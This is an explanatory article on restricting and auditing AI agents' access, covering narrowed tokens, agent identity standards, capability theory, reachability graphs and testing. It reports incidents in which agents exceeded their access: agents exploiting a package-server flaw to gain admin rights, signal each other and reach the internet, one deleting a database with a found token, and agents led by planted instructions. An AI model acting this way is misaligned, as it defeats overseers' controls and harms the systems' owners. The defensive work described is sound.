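| Access token | The agent | Reading this customer's orders and requesting refunds on them | One hour |
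| Transaction token | The programs that make up the order service | Every step of one £40 refund on one order | Five minutes |
| New access token | The program that handles money | Only the £40 payment, through the shop's payment service | One minute |

The order service exchanges the agent's token for the second token when the refund request arrives. This token is tied to that transaction, so someone who found it in a log file could not raise the amount or apply it to another order. One of the order service's programs then exchanges the second token for the third.

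This protects the later steps better than the first. If planted text led the agent to refund all the customer's past orders, each refund would be within the first token's scope, and the issuer would produce a correctly narrowed pair of tokens for each. To prevent that, the first token would have to be limited to the kettle.

Narrowing also depends on the issuer's rules, whereas a macaroon's signature guarantees it. *AIP* criticises exchanged tokens for containing no record of the original chain of authorisation. That criticism seems too strong for the draft, where an agent's access token names both the agent and the user it acts for. However, those two names don't identify every program in between.

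### Standards for agent identity

Token exchange can produce a suitable token only if the issuer knows which agent is asking, so standards bodies have also been working on agent identity. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, wrote a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft combines existing standards without proposing a new protocol. It would give each agent one unique identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key.

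Two of the draft's rules address failures that have already happened. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that planted text cannot trick it into revealing them. The server that issues tokens must also confirm any click on "approve" in the agent's own window with the user before it counts as authorisation. This would stop an agent that could answer its own prompts from authorising itself.

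An IETF working group on the identity of software has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is official work in progress but still some way from a standard. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), an identity consultant's guide to the proposals, covers two competitors, both named AAuth, that different people developed independently. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body.

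Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group responsible for OAuth met several times in September to examine whether some of its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. One assumption is that a person is present to consent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. If an agent has a permanent identifier, every service it contacts could build a record of its user's activity.

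NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how an organisation should issue and revoke the agent's keys. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk in November. It plans a project to demonstrate working systems. *Back to the Future*, an August NIST post based partly on those responses, argues that companies should not wait, because they can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens with existing standards. According to the post, consumers are a harder case, since they often just give an agent their password, and the service then cannot tell the agent from the customer.

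### Stolen tokens

In the object-capability model, a program cannot gain a capability by reading a file, because the operating system keeps the real reference where programs cannot read it. Any program that reads an ordinary internet token can normally use it. The same is true of a macaroon, although its restrictions limit what a thief could do with it.

The remedy is to tie the token to a key, as Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the agent can prove it has the key either when it opens the connection or by signing each request. The first method fails if a proxy ends the connection and starts a new one. Signed requests still work through a proxy, but someone who intercepts one may be able to send it again, so the service has to check that each request is recent and has not arrived before.

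Neither method helps against an intruder who controls the program that holds the key. If Hugging Face's cluster had tied the agents' tokens to a key, the agents could have supplied their own key when they requested the tokens. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the issuer check the state of an agent's software and machine before giving the agent a credential, which might catch some intrusions. They leave the choice of checks to each organisation.

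### Taking access back

An administrator can withdraw someone's access by deleting their name from an access list. Withdrawing a capability is harder because its holder may have passed copies to others. Classical systems get around this by giving out a reference to a go-between, an object that forwards requests to the real resource. The owner can later switch off the go-between, which cuts off everyone who depends on it, but only if the owner set it up before sharing access.

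A service can check a token's signature by itself, which is fast but doesn't show whether the token has been cancelled. Checking with the issuer each time catches a cancellation immediately, but it adds a request to every action and only works when the issuer is available.

Kasselman and colleagues prefer tokens that expire quickly, so that there is less need to cancel them. They also describe an alert system that lets an issuer tell services about a cancelled session or a suspected theft. Expiry works well against forgotten tokens but much less well against a fast agent. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token that expired after five minutes would still have lasted long enough to carry it out.

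### Writing the rules and checking them

Neither macaroons nor token exchange determines which restrictions a task needs. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate the agent's mission into permissions before the agent asks for a token, but their draft doesn't cover how to do this. *CAPMAS* argues that a perfect translation is impossible, because no finite list of permissions can capture everything people might ask for in ordinary language. It uses a small model to find the permissions that best match the request. This model resembles Noyan's classifier and could make the same kinds of mistake. CaMeL similarly depends on policies that a person has to write for each tool.

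The service that checks the tokens also has to work correctly. Narrowed tokens would not have kept OpenAI's agents from becoming administrators of the package server, because the agents exploited a flaw in the software that enforced the limits. Anyone who has a macaroon's secret key can issue unrestricted macaroons, so that key is as critical as the signing key stolen from Hugging Face.

This is a reason to keep the checking software small and separate from everything else, so that experts can examine it thoroughly. On the package server, by contrast, the program that checked tokens also unpacked software, ran plugins and fetched files from the internet.

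## Auditing what an agent can really reach

No single list of permissions shows everything an agent can reach, so a company that narrows an agent's tokens still has to check whether the agent can get the same access another way. Theorists in the 1970s proved that no general method can determine this for every system and every future change. Auditing one company's systems as they stand today is much easier, provided the auditor has a complete map of them.

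### What no general method can decide

A year after Saltzer and Schroeder asked their question about O'Hara, *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no method can answer such questions for every system. The paper describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, users or objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

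Harrison and colleagues showed that such commands can simulate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. In their construction, the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can predict this for every machine, so none can answer the safety question for every system. If commands cannot create new users or objects, a procedure can always answer the question, but it probably still takes impractically long in the worst case.

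The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners choose who may use their files. They give a method for deciding safety in one early and influential design of this kind. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long to check.

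The take-grant model makes a restricted form of the question even faster to answer. It represents a system as a graph, with arrows showing who has which rights over what. A program with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Programs can also create new objects and give up rights, but nothing else can change the graph. At Hugging Face, the node had what amounts to a take right over the storage driver.

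*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gave a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. Rights can travel only along certain chains of take and grant arrows, so a computer only needs to look for such a chain. Bishop notes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that this holds even if programs can create any number of new objects.

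Bishop also describes separate rules for how information moves. If one program can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass between them even though neither has gained any rights. OpenAI's agents used their package server as a message board in this way. An auditor who traced only the movement of rights would have missed this channel.

Auditors can find what an agent can reach through existing links with an ordinary graph search, but predicting every way that people and programs might later change who has access is an unsolvable problem. Auditors can allow for some future changes by assuming that any program able to pass on access will do so. This assumption produces false alarms, but it is reasonable for an agent because nobody can fully predict its behaviour.

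### A worked example

Suppose a company gives a coding agent permission to read the issue tracker and to write to a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages. A build runner, the machine that assembles the company's software, installs packages from the mirror. The runner also stores a deploy key that opens the production database and the backup store.

The auditor draws an arrow from each item to whatever it can read, change or control:

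- agent → package mirror
- agent → issue tracker
- package mirror → build runner
- build runner → deploy key
- deploy key → production database
- deploy key → backup store

To compute the agent's reach, the auditor starts at the agent and follows the arrows until no new items appear. The first step adds the mirror and the tracker, the two items the agent has permission to use. The second adds the runner, because a package the agent wrote can run code there. The third adds the key, and the fourth adds the database and the backups, bringing the total the agent can reach to six.

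*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, uses the term "blast radius" for how far the effects of an action can spread. One way to measure it is to count everything a user or program can access in such a graph, which makes it easy to compare repairs.

| Change | What the agent can still reach | Items |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mirror, tracker, runner, key, database, backups | 6 |
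| Narrow the key to the database | Mirror, tracker, runner, key, database | 5 |
| Move the key out of the runner | Mirror, tracker, runner | 3 |
| Have the runner install only packages the agent cannot write | Mirror, tracker | 2 |

Moving the key works only if the runner can't still use it indirectly. If the company gives the key to a deployment service that carries out every request from the runner, the agent can reach six items again, with the service in place of the key.

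The count also gives every item equal weight. Narrowing the key removes only one item, but that item is the backup store, so the company could still recover if the agent deleted the database. Parkinson and colleagues measure access more precisely by counting each pair of an operation and a resource, such as reading the database or deleting it.

The auditor should also consider who can influence the agent. If strangers can post in the issue tracker, the agent may follow instructions planted in an issue, so there is an arrow from the tracker to the agent. A stranger with no other account at the company could then reach seven items: the tracker, the agent and everything from the mirror to the backups.

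### The audit in order

In a real company, most of the work is finding the arrows. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. List the identities the agent can use and the tokens it holds or could find.
2. Read the actual scope of each token from the service that issued it.
3. Map which services accept each token, and which other systems rely on those services.
4. Compute what the agent can reach.
5. Compare this with logged use, and remove access that the work does not need.
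6. Test, with the owners' permission, that the remaining limits hold.

### Identities, tokens and scopes

Many companies regularly ask managers to confirm that their staff still need the access they have. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a classification of risks from software identities, warns that these reviews don't suit agents, so nobody checks the agents' access. It also describes accounts that stay active after their project ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing software's access on the same schedule as people's. This would add a lot of work, since Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found in 2023 that software identities outnumbered human ones ten to one. The report also found that more than 80% of the software identities were inactive.

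An audit needs more than a list of accounts, because an agent can use a token that nobody assigned to it. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of access that agents keep after using it, suggests reconstructing what an agent can reach from active tokens, delegated credentials, cached sessions and the state of the system that enforces the rules. For a coding agent, the auditor should also search every file the agent can open, since the agent at PocketOS found its token in such a file. The audit should also include the access the company has granted to outside vendors.

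The auditor then has to check what each token allows, whatever its name or purpose suggests. A single wildcard (a symbol that stands for any action) can cover a whole service. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) reports that one such entry at Amazon Web Services grants all 106 actions of the file storage service. The paper also describes ready-made policies that the cloud provider maintains. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy meant to show only descriptions of them. A customer's own records would not have shown the change.

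### Mapping the links

Established tools can do part of the mapping. BloodHound draws attack graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. It collects the accounts, groups, machines and permissions, then shows chains leading from an ordinary account to full control. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) calls this kind of analysis standard practice in enterprise security. For cloud permissions, Amazon offers IAM Access Analyzer and Google offers Security Command Center.

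A tool that reads one provider's records may miss a link that depends on how other software behaves. In the fictional company, the cloud provider's records might show that the deploy key opens the database, but they probably wouldn't show that the runner installs packages the agent can write. Someone who knows the build process would have to add that link.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compares two tests of whether the AI component of a trading application could place orders, which it was never supposed to do. The existing test searched one file for forbidden function names, but its list was out of date and omitted the functions that actually placed orders. Takashita's new test follows every chain of function calls it can find from the points where untrusted input enters. When Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application, the new test caught all eight and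 the old one caught two.

Takashita wrote the check and chose the holes, so the perfect score doesn't measure how many unfamiliar holes it would miss. On a second application, the check first reported three entry points that could reach dangerous functions when there were 11, because it failed to follow one kind of internal message and to recognise one way of naming a software module. All 11 turned out to be intentional, but the initial undercount shows why an auditor should try a mapping tool on more than one system and plant a few known links to see whether it finds them.

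Takashita also asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools and what each could do. Of its 143 tools, 43 were visible at the start of the session and 100 appeared only after a search. The hidden tools added no new kinds of effect, because the visible ones included a shell, which can run other programs. The shell alone could produce five of the ten kinds of effect, including changing files and using the network. The other five, such as publishing or contacting a person, required credentials that the shell did not have. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, so the exact numbers are uncertain. An auditor should still list the effects an agent can cause, because a list of tool names can make its access look much narrower than it is.

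### How much access goes unused

Once the map is complete, logs can show which access the agent has used. Published figures suggest that auditors will usually find plenty of unused access to remove. Microsoft reported in 2023 that identities used only 1% of their cloud permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers, about 1,500 each, and found that the workers used 4% of them over 90 days. Both companies sell access-control software. Their reports cover different kinds of access, so the difference between 1% and 4% is not evidence of improvement.

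Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined the source code of 789 open-source applications to determine which permissions each one needed. The applications were written for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. This average is misleading by itself because only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions, and wildcards, which can grant many permissions at once, account for much of the total. But 18.8% of the applications had unnecessary permissions that an intruder could use to gain further rights.

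In one of the applications, a task manager, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Sharing was a common source of excess permissions. Applications that used one policy for all their functions had an over-privilege ratio of about 96, compared with 3.6 for those with a separate policy for each function.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), from Tenable, another security vendor, found that in 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions.

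An unused permission may still be needed. A company may restore a backup once a year, so the permission to do so would look useless in a 90-day log. Amazon's Access Analyzer can write a narrower policy from a user's recent activity, but *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the result may be too strict.

A policy based on an agent's logs may also be too permissive. If the agent has used access its task did not require, the policy will make that access look legitimate. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's method avoids this by analyzing the code before deployment, but it would not work on an agent, because an agent's code doesn't show which services it will call.

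Logs also record indirect access under another identity. If the fictional agent reached the production database, the database's log would show the deploy key. An auditor who searched for the agent's own identity would find no entries and might conclude that the agent had never accessed the database.

### Permissions spread over several agents

An agent that can write to a shared queue can influence any agent that reads it. Permissions that look harmless separately may then combine, as they did when ServiceNow's ticket-sorting agent called on a second agent that could change records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such combinations before they cause harm.

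Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the agents' access spans enough of the company. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it is allowed to do, plus everything allowed to the agents it can reach by following the arrows. This deliberately overestimates, since an agent that can influence another may not be able to make it do everything it is allowed to do.

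To measure the span, Parisel places each resource in a tree of the company's divisions and teams. The distance between two resources is *F × 2^−(2D+1)*, where *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to a division one level below the top, so the distance between a sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22. If the smallest unit containing both resources is the company itself, the distance is 1.75 × 2^−1, or about 0.88. The security team chooses the distance at which an arrow counts.

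The method then looks for three patterns, which Parisel calls collusion, although the agents need not intend anything:

- An agent that can approve access influences the agent that would use it.
- An agent that would use the access influences the one that approves it.
- An agent and another that it influences can together reach areas that the company's policy keeps apart.

For example, one agent writes evidence for a review, and a second agent reads it and decides whether to release something to the first. Each agent's access is modest, so an auditor who checked the agents one at a time would pass both.

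Parisel evaluates the method only on this kind of worked example, with ten agents in an invented company. Parisel built the example to trigger particular warnings, and it leaves out the third pattern and direct messages between agents. There are no measurements from a real company, so nobody knows how many false alarms the method would raise or how many real problems it would miss.

If the requester and the approver had access only to one small team's resources, the distance would fall below the threshold for drawing an arrow, and the method would not report that one could manipulate the other. The distance also does not distinguish between reading a record and deleting it. The computation is small, at about 25 million comparisons for 100 agents with 50 permissions each, but someone has to describe the company's structure, approvals and boundaries accurately. Until someone tests the full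 method, its most useful part may be the advice to check who can influence each agent that approves requests.

### Links that the configuration does not show

All these methods start from how people have configured their systems, so they miss links that exist only because of an unknown software flaw. A map of OpenAI's test environment in May 2026 could have shown that agents could request packages and that the package server could contact the internet, but it would not have shown that the agents could use the server's connection for anything else.

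An auditor can account for unknown flaws by assuming that the agent has taken control of each shared service it can contact, and adding everything that service can reach to the list of what the agent can reach. Suppose the fictional company has moved its deploy key out of the runner, which leaves three items on the list. If the package mirror downloads packages from the internet, an agent that controlled the mirror could also reach the internet, a fourth item. The company could then restrict the mirror to a short list of addresses before anyone finds a flaw in it.

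Trusted services have to stay on the map because a right can leak through them. In early theoretical work, Harrison and colleagues suggested removing reliable users and programs from the table before checking for leaks. Li and Tripunitara point out that this is wrong, because a trusted party can still serve as an intermediary. They keep trusted parties in the analysis and assume only that these parties will not start any changes themselves. That assumption doesn't hold for a package server if an agent can take control of it and make it start changes.

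OpenAI makes a similar assumption in its new research environment, which is supposed to limit the damage if any single workload, service or machine is compromised, including through a previously unknown flaw. Even if agents took over a whole cluster, they should find few or no paths out. Separate controls are meant to stop a compromised service from loosening its own network restrictions.

Examining one service failure at a time, then pairs, is more useful than assuming that every service fails at once. That assumption would put almost everything in reach, which would not help anyone decide what to fix. With 20 shared services, there are 20 single failures and 190 pairs, which a computer can check quickly once the map exists.

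### Inventories that go out of date

An auditor's map of what an agent can reach can soon become outdated. Takashita simulated an extreme case, a network of 16,384 points whose links change in a repeating cycle of 14 steps. To keep two halves of the network permanently apart, a defender would have to block 8,192 links. Those links exist at only one step in the cycle, so a defender checking at a random moment would see no connection between the halves 93% of the time. The difference was much smaller on the real internet, where a defender relying on one day's map would have underestimated the number of links to block over the next two years by a factor of about two at most, leaving aside the internet's growth.

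Short-lived tokens make a company's systems somewhat more like the simulated network. If a nightly build receives a token for the production database that lasts ten minutes, an inventory taken at a random moment has only a 0.7% chance of including it. The auditor therefore has to record which tokens the issuer would grant, and to whom, as well as those that exist at the time.

The company should also update the map whenever someone connects a new tool, changes a role or adds a shared service. It still needs periodic checks to catch changes made by others, such as Amazon's accidental addition to its ready-made policy.

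### Testing that the limits hold

The last step is to try to break the limits on the map. The testers need permission from the owner of every system they might affect. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI showed that testers who use agents also need a boundary that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. The fictional company could copy the relevant systems, put a harmless marker in the copied database, and see whether an agent with the usual permissions can reach it.

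OpenAI argues that the July incident showed the need for more frequent, broader and faster testing. In August it said it was building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. These tests are meant to look for weaknesses across software, supporting services and configuration together, because testing each system separately can miss a path that runs through several. Other automated probes are meant to check that the security controls work as intended.

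The timing of the July incident supports frequent testing. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package server. A tester who had made the same three attempts might have declared the server secure, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later.

A successful test proves that a link exists, but a single failed test is only weak evidence that there isn't one. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, three attempts will all fail 99.7% of the time. The company would need about 3,000 independent failures, with no successes, to be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000, and that result would apply only to attempts of the same kind. Automation makes that many attempts practical. The company should also repeat the tests when it adopts a new model, even if nothing else has changed, because the new model may find a route that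 the old one missed.
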